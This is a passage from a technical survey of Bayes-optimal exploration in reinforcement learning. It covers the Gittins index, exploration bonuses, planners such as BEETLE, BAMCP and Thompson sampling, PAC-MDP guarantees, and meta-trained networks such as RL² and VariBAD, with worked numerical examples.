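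At $q = 0.1$, inspecting is still worthwhile even if the inspection is fairly unreliable or slow. An inspection that misses half of all unsound routes but never raises a false alarm is still worth 92.07, and a perfect inspection would be worth waiting for even if it took six steps. But these results depend on the traveller having the right $q$. If it believes that $q$ is 0.01 when the true figure is 0.3, it will proceed without inspecting.

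### The Gittins index

With several unknown machines, the number of possible joint beliefs grows exponentially with the number of machines. If the learner can hold any of 100 beliefs about each of ten machines, there are $10^{20}$ joint beliefs. Gittins and Jones found in the 1970s that the learner can still work out the optimal policy by looking at one machine at a time. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) shows how unlikely this seemed by repeating a story in which a mathematician says the multi-armed bandit problem is not the kind of problem that can be solved.

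The method is to compare each uncertain machine with a certain one. Take a single machine with its current belief, and imagine that the only alternative is a machine that pays a fixed amount $g$ at every step. The learner may start with the uncertain machine and switch to the fixed one whenever it likes. If $g$ is high, it should take the fixed payment at once, and if $g$ is low, it should try the uncertain machine first. The Gittins index is the value of $g$ at which the two are equally good. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) gives it as a ratio, which in slightly different notation reads

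$$G(b) = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t R_t\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\big]}$$

Here $\tau$ is any rule for when to stop playing the machine, based on its results so far. The index is the highest average reward per unit of discounted time that the learner can get from the machine by choosing when to stop.

For a machine with a uniform prior and a discount factor of 0.9, the index is about 0.70, while the expected payment on the next pull is only 0.5. The extra 0.20 is the value of the chance to learn. After one failure, the index falls to about 0.50. A learner with a fixed alternative of 0.6 would therefore try the machine and leave if the first pull failed, as in the four-step problem. A learner with an alternative of 0.75 would never try it.

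A machine with the belief Beta(50,50) also has an expected payment of 0.5, but its index is below 0.55, because there is little left to learn about it. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* proves more generally that, for normally distributed rewards, the index never falls when the prior variance rises.

Under the optimality theorem, as Scully and Terenin present it, a policy is optimal if and only if it always picks an option with the highest index. They use a small example to show why simpler scores fail. A player has three boxes and finally keeps the contents of one. The third box is already open and contains 10. Opening either of the others costs 1. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. Their expected contents are 7 and 3.6, so both look worse than the 10 in hand. Looking one step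 ahead corrects that mistake by accounting for the player's option to fall back on the 10. The expected improvement, after the opening cost, is 1 for the first box and 0.6 for the second, which favors the first. But starting with the first box gives an expected total of 11.3, while starting with the second gives 11.4. The Gittins indices are 12 and 13, so the index policy correctly opens the second box first.

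The theorem depends on special conditions. The options must be independent, and each must stay unchanged while the learner plays another. The horizon must be infinite with constant discounting, or the options must have a natural end, as the boxes do. Two similar slopes are not independent, because climbing one gives evidence about the other. The untried route breaks another condition, because the traveller can take it without inspecting it first. Scully and Terenin treat optional inspection as a harder problem in which the index is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

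The index rule is also not generally Bayes-optimal when the number of steps is fixed. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) gives a two-armed example in which the index rule switches to the second arm once that arm's prior mean exceeds about 0.082, while the Bayes-optimal policy switches only above 0.116. The practical loss seems to be small. The two policies behaved almost identically in that paper's experiments with two arms and short horizons, and *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) also finds the index rule very close to optimal at small horizons.

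### Abandoning the better option

A Bayes-optimal learner can settle permanently on the wrong machine. With the fixed alternative of 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.9, the unknown machine is the better one with probability 0.4. In those cases its average success probability is 0.8, so its first pull fails one time in five, and the learner never pulls it again. The rover does slightly worse. After a single attempt, it abandons about 22% of the slopes worth climbing.

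Economists call this incomplete learning. Rothschild described it in 1974 for a seller trying out prices. According to *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (2012), the optimal Bayesian policy always settles on one arm after a finite number of visits to the others, and that arm need not be the best. McLennan showed that the same can happen to a seller who can choose any price in a continuous range.

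This isn't a defect by the learner's own standard. When it stops exploring, it has already accounted for the chance that it is wrong, and further exploration would lose more reward on average than it would gain. To be certain of eventually identifying the better machine, a learner must never abandon either one for good, so it loses reward by pulling machines that look bad.

A seller who doesn't know which market it is in has to weigh the possibilities somehow, and expected revenue is one way to do that, even if the seller only ever faces one market. The pricing paper raises the objection, which many sellers would share, that such a seller cares about revenue in its own market and not about an average over markets it might have faced. This objection has more force for a seller who dislikes risk or doesn't trust the prior.

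The more serious worry is that the prior is wrong, because the policy stops collecting the data that would reveal the error. Suppose every machine of a certain make pays with probability 0.8, but each learner starts from a uniform prior. One learner in five will see a failure first and switch to the machine that pays 0.6. Its belief about the first machine then stays at Beta(1,2), because it never tries that machine again.

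Jacko distinguishes a tradition going back to Robbins, which puts finding the better arm first, from those of Berry and Gittins, which balance learning against immediate reward. In the latter two, the horizon or the discount factor determines how much immediate reward is worth giving up to learn, and a longer horizon justifies more exploration.

### Splitting value into information and opportunity

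In Lidayan and colleagues' main example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed where it can eat for 21 points per step. There is a bush nearby, and the caterpillar loses 5 points when it moves between the two. With probability 0.1 the bush has better food, worth 150 points per step, and otherwise it has none. The discount factor is 0.95.

Eating at the weed forever is worth 420. A caterpillar that plans with average rewards, as in the mean MDP, values moving to the bush and staying there at 280, so it never leaves the weed. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar plans to come back if the bush turns out to be empty, which makes the trip worth 600. If the discount factor were below about 0.815, the trip would be worth less than staying, and even the Bayes-optimal caterpillar would remain at the weed.

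Lidayan and colleagues use the history $h$ in place of the belief and divide the optimal value of a hyperstate into two parts:

$$V^*(s,h) = \underbrace{V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{opportunity}} + \underbrace{V^*(s,h) - V^*(s,h_0)}_{\text{information}}$$

The value of opportunity is what the physical state would be worth to a learner with only its initial knowledge, $h_0$. The value of information is the change in value due to what the learner has learned since. For a caterpillar that has just arrived at the bush and knows nothing about it, the state is worth 637. If the caterpillar eats there and finds food, the value rises to 3,000, so the value of information is +2,363. If it finds nothing, the value falls to 394, because it loses 5 points and has to go back, and the value of information is −243.

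The value of information can be negative here without contradicting the proof above because Lidayan and colleagues define it differently. They compare the learner's value after a particular piece of news with its value before any news, so bad news counts as a loss. The proof is about the average over all possible news. Here that average is 0.1 × 2,363 − 0.9 × 243, or about 18 points, which is what the caterpillar would gain on average if it could see on arrival whether the bush has food instead of spending a step to find out.

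The split is meant to explain the artificial rewards, or bonuses, that designers of learning algorithms often add to the real rewards to encourage exploration. Some bonuses, such as one for visiting new states, stand in for the value of information, while others, such as one for being near the goal, stand in for the value of opportunity. A bonus misleads the learner when it doesn't match the value it is supposed to represent. In the best-known case, the "noisy TV", a learner that gets a bonus for observations it failed to predict can watch a screen of random images forever, because it never learns to predict them, even though they never help it earn any real reward.

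Lidayan and colleagues prove which bonuses are safe in this respect. Let $\phi(h)$ be any score for how desirable a history is, and let the bonus at each step be

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

The discounted bonuses cancel in pairs over a whole lifetime. If the score is bounded, only $-\phi(h_0)$ remains, which is the same for every policy. The bonuses therefore cannot change which policy is Bayes-optimal, although they can make that policy easier for an algorithm to find. Conversely, for any bonus that doesn't have this form, there is some problem in which it makes a different policy look best.

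They tested this on a bandit with two arms, one giving a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and ten pulls in each game. They trained a neural network over many games to learn to play well within each one. Without bonuses, the network started by exploring too much and improved slowly. They then set $\phi$ to the number of times the network had pulled whichever arm gave the first reward. The network improved faster and still reached the optimal strategy. When they instead added the same number directly to the reward as a bonus, the network never reached it. If the bad arm gave the first reward, continuing to pull that arm maximized the total of rewards and bonuses, whatever happened next.

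The theorem covers the search for a Bayes-optimal way of learning. For an ordinary algorithm that is only looking for a good policy in one environment, Lidayan and colleagues also require that $\phi$ be bounded and never decrease during training. They show that the best policy under the altered rewards then eventually comes arbitrarily close to the true optimum. In a standard test, a car has to rock itself out of a valley. Given a direct bonus for distance from the valley floor, the car avoided the goal to keep collecting the bonus. It learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without any bonus when $\phi$ was a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far. Researchers still have to choose a useful $\phi$ by hand. A poor choice can slow the search for the best policy, though the theorem guarantees that it won't change which policy is best.

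## Approximating the Bayes-optimal policy by planning

A computer can solve the rover's BAMDP almost instantly, but the Chain with unknown transitions has too many hyperstates for an exact planner to look more than a few steps ahead. Larger problems require approximating the Bayes-optimal policy. Some methods plan over only a sample of future beliefs to reduce computation. Methods that need even less computation plan as though the learner will never learn anything new, and compensate by adding randomness or a bonus for exploring.

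### BEETLE: planning before the agent starts

With two candidate slopes, each plan's expected return was a straight line in the weight on "good". If the success probability $p$ can take any value, a plan's expected return is a function of $p$, called an "alpha-function". A rover that climbs once and then samples soil at camp forever has an expected return of $9 + 1.8p$. If it climbs a second time whenever the first climb succeeds, the expected return is $9 + 0.99p + 1.458p^2$. Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006) proved in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* that when the states are discrete, alpha-functions are always polynomials in the unknown probabilities. Adding a step to a plan only multiplies polynomials by unknown probabilities and sums the results, which gives another polynomial.

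Polynomials are convenient because the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and higher powers have simple formulas under a Beta or Dirichlet belief. Under the uniform prior the first two averages are 1/2 and 1/3, so the two plans are worth 9.90 and 9.98, just below the 10 for staying at camp. A plan that allows a third climb after two successes is worth 10.06. A planner therefore has to look three climbs ahead to find a plan that is better than staying at camp.

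Poupart and colleagues' algorithm, BEETLE, does its planning before the agent starts. It first simulates a simple policy, such as a random one, to sample hyperstates that the agent might reach. At each one, it applies the Bellman equation, using the best existing polynomial for each possible next hyperstate, and stores the result as a new polynomial. The number of terms could be multiplied by the number of states at every step, so BEETLE replaces each new polynomial with the closest combination of a fixed set of simpler functions. Once the agent is running, it only updates its counts and looks up the best action, which took less than 0.3 seconds in the experiments.

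BEETLE keeps the central feature of Bayes-optimal behaviour by valuing an action partly for what the agent could do with the result. It is less accurate at hyperstates unlike those in its sample and where the fixed functions fit the true polynomials poorly. Poupart and colleagues tested it on the Chain with three amounts of prior knowledge. The table gives total reward over 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs. An agent that knew the environment would score 3,677.

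| What the agent has to learn | Unknown parameters | BEETLE | Mean MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slip probability for both actions | 1 | 3,650 | 3,642 |
| A separate slip probability for each action | 2 | 3,648 | 3,257 |
| All transitions | 40 | 1,754 | 3,078 |

With a single slip probability, every action is equally informative, so the agent doesn't need to explore and planning with the mean MDP works just as well. With two, planning for information helps. With 40, BEETLE scored far below the simpler method. A better prior helped, but not reliably. When Poupart and colleagues added correct information worth 10, 20 or 30 observations to each set of counts, BEETLE scored 3,453, 2,034 and 3,656 respectively. A later extension of BEETLE handles limits on expected cost.

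### Sparse sampling

A tree search plans from the agent's current hyperstate before each real action, whereas BEETLE has to prepare for every situation the agent might meet. A full tree would branch on every action and every possible next state. Sparse sampling, which Kearns, Mansour and Ng proposed in 1999, simulates only a few random outcomes of each action. It updates the belief after each outcome and continues to a fixed depth. It then works backwards, averaging over outcomes and choosing the best action at each hyperstate.

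With enough samples, planning over sampled outcomes keeps the Bayes-optimal reasoning and loses only precision. The amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with search depth. With two actions and four samples of each at every step, a search ten steps deep has to simulate more than a billion outcomes.

Grover and colleagues make the tree smaller by choosing between short policies instead of single actions. Their planner draws several environments from the belief, solves each one, and tries out the resulting policies for a fixed number of steps before branching again. With four policies, four trial runs of each and five steps per run, a ten-step search needs 272 runs. However, no candidate policy deliberately gathers information, because each is optimal for some fully known environment, where there is never a reason to do so. On the untried route,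 for example, no candidate would include an inspection.

### BAMCP and root sampling

Bayes-Adaptive Monte-Carlo Planning (BAMCP) is the tree search that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2012. Before each real action it repeats the following steps until its time runs out:

1. Draw one complete environment from the current belief.
2. Starting from the current hyperstate, simulate a path down the tree. At each hyperstate, take the action with the highest value of $\bar Q_a + c\sqrt{\log N / N_a}$, where $\bar Q_a$ is the average return that earlier simulations got from action $a$, $N_a$ is the number of times they tried it, and $N$ is their number of visits to the hyperstate.
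3. Use the drawn environment to generate every next state on the path.
4. On reaching a hyperstate that is not yet in the tree, add it, and estimate its value by following a simple policy for the remaining steps.
5. Include the return in the averages for all the actions on the path.

The square-root term sends some simulations to actions the search has rarely tried, and most of the others go to actions that look good. After the simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average return.

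BAMCP uses root sampling, which means that it never updates a belief inside the tree. It still accounts for learning, because the models in the simulations that reach a given history are distributed according to the posterior for that history. Suppose BAMCP simulates a first climb on 3,000 slopes whose success probabilities are drawn from the uniform prior. About 1,500 of these climbs succeed, mostly on good slopes, because those are more likely to produce a success. The success probabilities of these 1,500 slopes follow the distribution Beta(2,1), so a second climb would succeed on about 1,000 of them, which matches the 2/3 that Bayes' rule gives.

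Guez and colleagues prove by induction that the environments reaching each hyperstate in the tree are distributed according to the posterior at that hyperstate. The proof requires that action choices within the tree do not depend on which environment BAMCP drew. If the simulated rover's choices depended on whether the slope was actually good, it would climb only good slopes, and the search would overestimate its return.

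With enough simulations, the estimated value of the current hyperstate converges to the Bayes-optimal value, apart from a small error caused by cutting off the horizon. The theorem needs a suitable constant $c$, such as one above the maximum reward divided by $1-\gamma$. For a maximum reward of 1 and the discount factor of 0.95 in Guez and colleagues' standard tests, that means a $c$ above 20, but they set it to 3. There is no guarantee for a limited number of simulations. If the best plan begins with a series of poor rewards, the search can leave it largely unexplored for a long time.

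BAMCP scored 965 in a 264-state maze where an agent collects flags over 20,000 steps. The next best planner that Guez and colleagues ran scored 671. BAMCP sampled only the parts of each environment that the simulated path needed, which made it 35 times as fast in the maze.

Guez and colleagues also built a much larger test, an infinite grid in which each column has a hidden parameter $p_i$ and each row a hidden parameter $q_j$. The cell where they cross holds a reward of 1 with probability $p_i q_j$, and the agent can collect it once. When the agent finds an empty cell, it learns something about the whole row and column. The posterior has no simple formula, so a planner that updated beliefs inside its tree would need a slow approximation at every hyperstate. BAMCP needs that approximation only for the agent's real history. It collected more reward when it had longer to plan, and less when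 it was given a prior with the row and column parameters swapped.

Comparisons between planners are less settled than such results suggest. Grover and colleagues reran BAMCP on the same maze with its original code and the same time limit. It scored 738, while their own planner scored 945. They chose each method's settings on separate trial runs, whereas Guez and colleagues reported the best setting for each method. This may explain part of the difference.

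### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling also draws an environment from the belief, but it draws only one and treats it as the true one. The agent solves this environment, takes the action that is optimal in it, observes the result, updates its belief and draws again. A variant, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, uses the same drawn environment for a whole episode. Both methods only require the agent to solve ordinary MDPs.

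Thompson sampling keeps the posterior and tries each action about as often as that action is likely to be the best. Guez and colleagues cite proofs that its regret in bandits can match the theoretical minimum over the long run. Regret is the reward lost compared with someone who knows the best machine. But Thompson sampling ignores how much time is left and what the information would be worth.

In the two-machine example, the known machine yields an average of 0.6 points per step and the other has a uniform prior on $p$. The value of $p$ that Thompson sampling draws exceeds 0.6 with probability 0.4, so it tries the unknown machine first with that probability, however many steps remain. The Bayes-optimal learner tries the unknown machine first when four steps remain, but not when three or fewer do. Over four steps, Thompson sampling averages 2.33 points, less than the 2.4 from playing the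 known machine throughout. After one failure, it still tries the unknown machine again with probability 0.16 at each step. These retries lose reward over a short horizon, but they are also why Thompson sampling rarely abandons the better machine for good.

The lack of planning matters more in problems with several states. Guez and colleagues describe an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor and doesn't know which end has the reward. If it samples a new environment at every step, it turns back half the time. With ten steps to either end, it needs 100 steps on average to reach one, while the Bayes-optimal agent picks a direction and arrives in ten. The agent can avoid this particular problem by keeping the same sampled environment for a whole episode.

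Thompson sampling doesn't help on the untried route. The route's condition is known in each sampled world, so inspecting it there would only waste a step. The traveller takes the route if it is sound in the sampled world and otherwise stays on the known one. Thompson sampling therefore never inspects the route, whatever the value of $q$.

The traveller is more likely to try the new route if it draws a new world more often. Suppose $q = 0.5$ and a fall into the trap carries over from one episode to the next. A traveller that draws only once takes the new route with probability 0.5. If it draws again every episode, it has that same chance each time until it tries the new route, because using the known route teaches it nothing about the new one. After ten episodes it has almost certainly tried the new route. The Bayes-optimal policy would take the known route even if no inspection were available,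 because the new route is worth 50 and the known one 60.

| Method | Chance of the trap, $q=0.1$ | Return | Chance of the trap, $q=0.5$ | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal, with inspection | 0% | 95.0 | 0% | 79.2 |
| Mean MDP | 10% | 90.0 | 0% | 60.0 |
| Thompson sampling, one draw | 9% | 87.0 | 25% | 55.0 |
| Thompson sampling, repeated draws | 10% | 90.0 | 50% | 50.1 |

The returns use the traveller's discount factor of 0.99 and an unlimited number of steps. The last row assumes that the known route pays 0.6 per step and that the traveller draws a new world at every step. If the traveller instead draws one every ten steps, each ten-step stretch on the known route earns 5.74 discounted points and delays the next draw, which raises the return at $q = 0.5$ slightly, to 50.9.

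### Bonuses on the mean MDP

The mean MDP is cheap to solve, but it gives the agent no reason to explore. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, add one in the form of a bonus. At each step, their Bayesian Exploration Bonus algorithm (BEB) averages the transitions under the current belief, adds

$$\frac{k}{1 + n(s,a)}$$

to the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and solves the resulting MDP with an ordinary method such as value iteration. The agent takes the best action, updates its counts and repeats the calculation. Here $n(s,a)$ is the total of the Dirichlet counts for that state and action, including those from the prior, and $k$ sets the size of the bonus.

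The form of the bonus comes from how quickly a belief can change. One more observation changes the forecast probabilities by at most $2/(1+n)$ in total, so the possible benefit of learning shrinks at a similar rate. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of $H$ steps, Kolter and Ng show that $k = 2H^2$ is large enough for BEB never to undervalue a hyperstate compared with the Bayes-optimal value. They then prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, BEB's expected return from its current hyperstate is within $\epsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal return at all but

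$$O\!\left(\frac{|S||A|H^6}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{|S||A|}{\delta}\right)$$

steps, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The proof covers a version that stops updating its belief about an action after enough observations.

The guarantee is much weaker in practice than it sounds. For the Chain with a horizon of 6 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the fraction alone is about 47 million steps, while Kolter and Ng's experiment lasted 5,000. The theorem's $k$ would be 72, but the best value they found was 2.5. On the two machines, an agent that always looked four steps ahead would use $k = 32$. It would keep pulling the unknown machine until it had failed 53 times in a row, whereas the Bayes-optimal learner with four steps left gives up after one failure.

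BEB thus gives unfamiliar actions extra credit without calculating how much each one deserves. The right $k$ depends on the problem. Guez and colleagues (2012) tuned $k$ separately for each task in their experiments. BEB came within two points of BAMCP's score of 388 on a task with two loops, but in the maze it scored 185 against BAMCP's 965.

### Near-Bayesian and PAC-MDP learning

BEB's guarantee compares it with the Bayes-optimal policy. An older kind of guarantee compares the learner with someone who already knows the environment. An algorithm is PAC-MDP, short for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes", if in every MDP, with probability at least $1-\delta$, its expected return satisfies

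$$V^{A_t}(s_t) \ge V^*(s_t) - \epsilon$$

at all but a limited number of steps. Here $A_t$ is the policy the algorithm is following at step $t$, and $V^*$ is the optimal value in the true environment. The number of exceptions must be polynomial in $|S|$, $|A|$, $H$, $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\delta$.

Kolter and Ng prove that no algorithm of this type can be PAC-MDP if its bonus shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$. In their counterexample, one machine gives a reward with probability 3/4, which the agent doesn't know, and another gives a known reward slightly below 3/4. After $n$ pulls, the first machine's observed average typically differs from 3/4 by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$. A bonus that shrinks faster eventually becomes too small to offset a low observed average. With probability above 0.15, the agent then switches to the known machine and never collects the data that would correct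 its estimate.

Kolter and Ng state, without a separate proof, that Bayesian exploration itself isn't PAC-MDP either. The earlier two-machine example shows this. If the unknown machine pays with probability 0.8, the Bayes-optimal learner with a discount factor of 0.9 abandons it forever in one run in five. The learner's expected return from every later step is then 6, when 8 is possible. A PAC-MDP algorithm with $\epsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$ would have to limit the number of such steps in at least nine runs out of ten.

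A PAC-MDP learner has to explore enough to do well in every environment, including those with very low prior probability. But neither this guarantee nor BEB's protects against traps, because both measure performance from the state the learner has already reached. Once the learner is in a trap where every action earns nothing, any policy is optimal.

### EUBRL

Researchers are still refining the bonus approach. Ma and Lee (2025), in *EUBRL*, point out that adding a bonus to an unreliable reward estimate leaves the errors of the estimate in place. Their algorithm shifts weight from one to the other:

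$$r(s,a) = (1 - u)\,\bar r(s,a) + u\,E(s,a), \qquad u = \frac{E(s,a)}{E_{\max}}$$

$E(s,a)$ measures epistemic uncertainty about the action's reward and transitions, $E_{\max}$ is its largest possible value, and $\bar r$ is the average reward under the belief. An agent that is very uncertain about an action mostly ignores its estimated reward and seeks information. As the agent learns, it relies more on the estimate. EUBRL updates the belief, solves the mean MDP with this altered reward, acts, and repeats.

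For a class of priors that includes the standard Dirichlet counts, Ma and Lee bound both EUBRL's regret and the number of steps on which it is worse than optimal by more than $\epsilon$. For long enough runs and small enough $\epsilon$, these bounds match the best worst-case guarantee any algorithm can have, up to logarithmic factors. Both measures compare EUBRL with the optimal policy for the true environment, so the bounds show that it learns efficiently, not that it is close to Bayes-optimal. EUBRL can still fail if its prior is both confident and wrong. Ma and Lee construct a bandit in which, with such a prior, it is likely to stay with the worse machine.

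On the Chain with all transitions unknown, EUBRL averaged 3,473 over 500 runs, with a standard error of 16. BEB scored 3,430, and two other bonus methods scored 3,462 and 3,465, so EUBRL's lead over those two is within the margin of error. Thompson sampling is listed at 3,158, the mean MDP at 3,078 and BEETLE at 1,754. These three figures match those in Poupart and colleagues' 2006 paper exactly, so they probably don't come from new runs under the same conditions.

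EUBRL's advantage was clearer on larger problems with rare rewards. One was a random version of DeepSea, a grid the agent has to cross to find the main reward in the far corner. With a prior that encouraged more exploration, EUBRL solved it in every run.

### Risks the exact policy would refuse

An approximation can perform well on average and still take gambles that the Bayes-optimal policy would reject. Guez and colleagues' 2014 paper gives a simple example with two actions. One always earns 0, and the other earns 1 in one possible world but incurs a large penalty in another. If the penalty is 100 and the bad world has probability 0.1, the risky action has an expected reward of −9.1, so the Bayes-optimal agent chooses the safe one. Thompson sampling draws the good world 90% of the time and then takes the risky action, which gives an average reward of about −8.2. Increasing the penalty lowers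 this average without limit, because Thompson sampling chooses the risky action with the probability that it is the better one, regardless of how much it loses in the bad world.

The same thing happened in a larger experiment. The agent faced a series of tasks, each with three arms with possible rewards of 5, 2, 0, −1 or −10, and it could skip any task. All five rewards were equally likely in advance, so an arm the agent knew nothing about had an expected reward of −0.8. When the agent can learn little about the next task from earlier ones, the best policy is to skip. But a single random draw of three arms contains at least one positive reward 78% of the time, so Thompson sampling usually plays. BAMCP skipped more tasks as they became less alike. It kept its return close to 0 when skipping was the only way to avoid losses, while Thompson sampling lost reward.

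Bonuses create a similar problem because they depend on how little the agent knows about an action, not on how much harm the action could do. On the untried route with $q = 0.5$ and no inspection, a bonus of more than 10 points makes the traveller accept an even chance of the trap. EUBRL gives no weight to an action's estimated reward when uncertainty about the action is at its maximum, so a prior belief that the action has a low reward doesn't affect the reward EUBRL assigns it until the agent has learned something about it.

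Even BAMCP, which converges to the Bayes-optimal policy, can miss a rare disaster if it runs too few simulations. Suppose an unsound route loses 100,000 points instead of earning nothing, and $q$ is 0.001. Without an inspection, the expected return of the new route is about zero, so the Bayes-optimal traveller stays on the known one. A search with 500 simulations has a 61% chance of never drawing an unsound route, in which case it will usually choose the new one. More simulations would correct the error, but the search's estimates would not show that more were needed. A designer who relies on the Bayes-optimal policy's caution therefore has to test whether the planner that will actually run is as cautious, using its real time limit and deliberately including rare disasters.

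## Training a network to behave like a Bayes-optimal learner

The planners described so far start from an explicit prior, and most of them do a lot of computation before each action. A designer who can simulate many different environments can instead train a neural network on them in advance. Choosing an action then takes a single pass through the network. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning because the network learns how to learn. The designer needs a program that generates environments, but no formula for the prior or the posterior.

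### Why training for return leads to the Bayes-optimal policy

Training repeats one cycle. The program draws an environment $M$ from a distribution $p(M)$, and the network acts in it for a fixed learning period, receiving each action, result and reward as input. The training algorithm then adjusts the network's weights $w$ to make actions that led to high returns more likely. It clears the network's memory and draws the next environment. Over $N$ draws, this raises

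$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J_{M_i}(\pi_w) \;\approx\; \sum_M p(M)\, J_M(\pi_w)$$

The right side is the quantity that the Bayes-optimal policy maximises, with the training distribution as the prior.

Suppose the training slopes for the rover have success probabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The first climb fails on about half of them, and on those slopes the average success probability is 1/3. A network that keeps climbing after a failure therefore loses return on average, and training makes it less likely to do so. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network, because the slopes that produce a given history already follow the posterior. BAMCP needs no belief updates inside its tree for the same reason.

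The argument only holds if the network can store what the Bayes-optimal policy needs to remember. Without memory, the rover's best policy is to stay at camp for 10 points, while the Bayes-optimal policy earns 10.4. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues point out that the network needs enough capacity to represent every state the optimal policy distinguishes, and that no precise measure of this capacity was known. Choosing between two unknown slot machines for 20 pulls involves 8,855 different sets of win and loss counts. The argument also requires training to find the best weights, and gradient methods can get stuck at worse ones.

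The designer must also count the return over the whole learning period. With four pulls to divide between the machine that always pays 0.6 and the one with a uniform prior, the Bayes-optimal expected total is 2.433. If the designer scores only the last pull, the network can maximize its score by pulling the unknown machine three times, which raises the expected value of the last pull to 0.65. Its expected total is then only 2.15, less than the 2.4 from never exploring.

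### RL² and VariBAD

Duan and colleagues introduced RL² in 2016. It uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory vector $m$ from one step to the next:

$$m_t = g_w(x_t, m_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = f_w(x_t, m_{t-1})$$

The input $x_t$ contains the current state, the last action and the last reward. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory $m$ changes, so $m$ has to hold everything the agent learns about a new environment.

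If a task consists of several episodes, the agent goes back to the starting position after each one but keeps its memory. *VariBASed* (De Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) stresses that only a change of environment should reset the belief, and that training should also count the returns from later episodes. An agent can then spend its first episode looking for a goal and go straight to it in the next.

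RL² leaves the network to work out for itself what to remember. VariBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues published in 2020, trains a separate part of the network to produce a belief. An encoder reads the history $\tau$ and outputs a distribution $q(z \mid \tau)$ over a short list of numbers $z$ that stands for the unknown environment. A decoder uses $z$ to predict transitions and rewards. The two are trained together to raise a lower bound on the log probability of the observed history:

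$$\log p(\tau) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid\tau)}\big[\log p(\tau \mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\tau)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term on the right is higher when $z$ helps to predict what happened. The second penalizes moving the belief away from the prior $p(z)$, so a move raises the total only when the history supports it. The policy chooses actions based on the physical state and the encoder's output, which together form an approximate hyperstate.

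According to Soufi Enavati, Honari and Najjaran (2025), in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer Encoder-Decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, VariBAD prevents the policy's training signal from changing the encoder because that signal is noisy and could tie the belief to the current policy's behavior. Their own method goes further and leaves actions out of the belief model's input. This makes the belief easier to reuse with other policies, but it can discard evidence. On the Chain, for example, a return to the start is common after one action and rare after the other, so a learner that doesn't record its action can't tell whether the return was surprising.

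### Comparing trained networks with known solutions

Mikulik and colleagues tested the theory on problems small enough to have known solutions. They used ten prediction tasks, such as forecasting the next toss of a biased coin, and four two-armed bandits. Every episode lasted 20 steps and began with a new draw from the prior. The networks had a standard type of recurrent memory, with 32 units per layer for prediction and 256 for bandits.

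For each task they trained ten networks and compared their average behaviour with the exact Bayesian forecasts or, in the bandits, with the rewards earned by the Gittins index policy. The differences were very small. The networks behaved differently early in training but converged on nearly the same policy. In the examples they show, networks trained on only 20 steps also behaved well for 30. The index policy is not always exactly optimal over a fixed number of steps, so in the bandits the networks matched a very close approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy.

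Mikulik and colleagues then tested whether the networks also track the same information as a Bayesian learner. They trained a second network to translate the Bayesian learner's counts into the trained network's memory. When they fed the translated memory back into the trained network, its outputs stayed close to the originals. Translating in the other direction also worked. The similarity of the memories themselves is weaker evidence. Untrained networks often scored about as well on that measure, since even random weights can preserve a good deal of information about past inputs.

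These tasks have no physical state that actions can change, so they contain no traps and no long sequences of steps towards a distant reward. The results on them show that training can reach the Bayes-optimal policy when that policy is fairly simple.

### Searching inside a learned belief

VariBASeD, a method by De Vries and colleagues, combines a learned belief with planning. Before each action, it simulates between 8 and 32 possible futures. The policy network proposes actions in each one, the model generates rewards and next states, and the encoder updates the belief after every simulated step. The search then copies the more promising futures and drops the others. The policy network learns to imitate the actions this search selects. An earlier extension of VariBAD also added planning, but it didn't update the belief within the search.

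De Vries and colleagues tested VariBASeD on a small grid with uncertain rewards and on the task of finding the highest point of an unknown function, with 30 training runs for each setting. On the grid, performance improved clearly as the search went from one step ahead with 8 futures to four steps ahead with 32. The depth and the number of futures increased together, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered. On the other task, adding futures made performance slightly worse. They suspect that the noise of a smaller search had helped the agent explore during training.

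Their version of RL² did not learn either task. They acknowledge that poor tuning may be the reason, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much VariBASeD improves on RL². But RL² had the right objective and still failed, which shows that learning Bayes-optimal behaviour also depends on successful optimisation.

### Exact updates on learned features

VariBAD's encoder only approximates the posterior. *Meta-RL with Bayesian Linear Task Models* (You and Kurniawati, 2025) avoids this approximation by restricting how environments can differ. Neural networks turn each state and action into a list of features, which all environments share. The next state and the reward are linear functions of these features plus noise. Only the coefficients and the noise level vary between environments, so the belief is over these quantities.

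Linear models have an exact Bayesian update. With a single feature $c$ and an unknown coefficient for the reward, the average coefficient under the belief goes from $m$ to

$$m' = \frac{\xi m + \sum_i c_i r_i}{\xi + \sum_i c_i^2}$$

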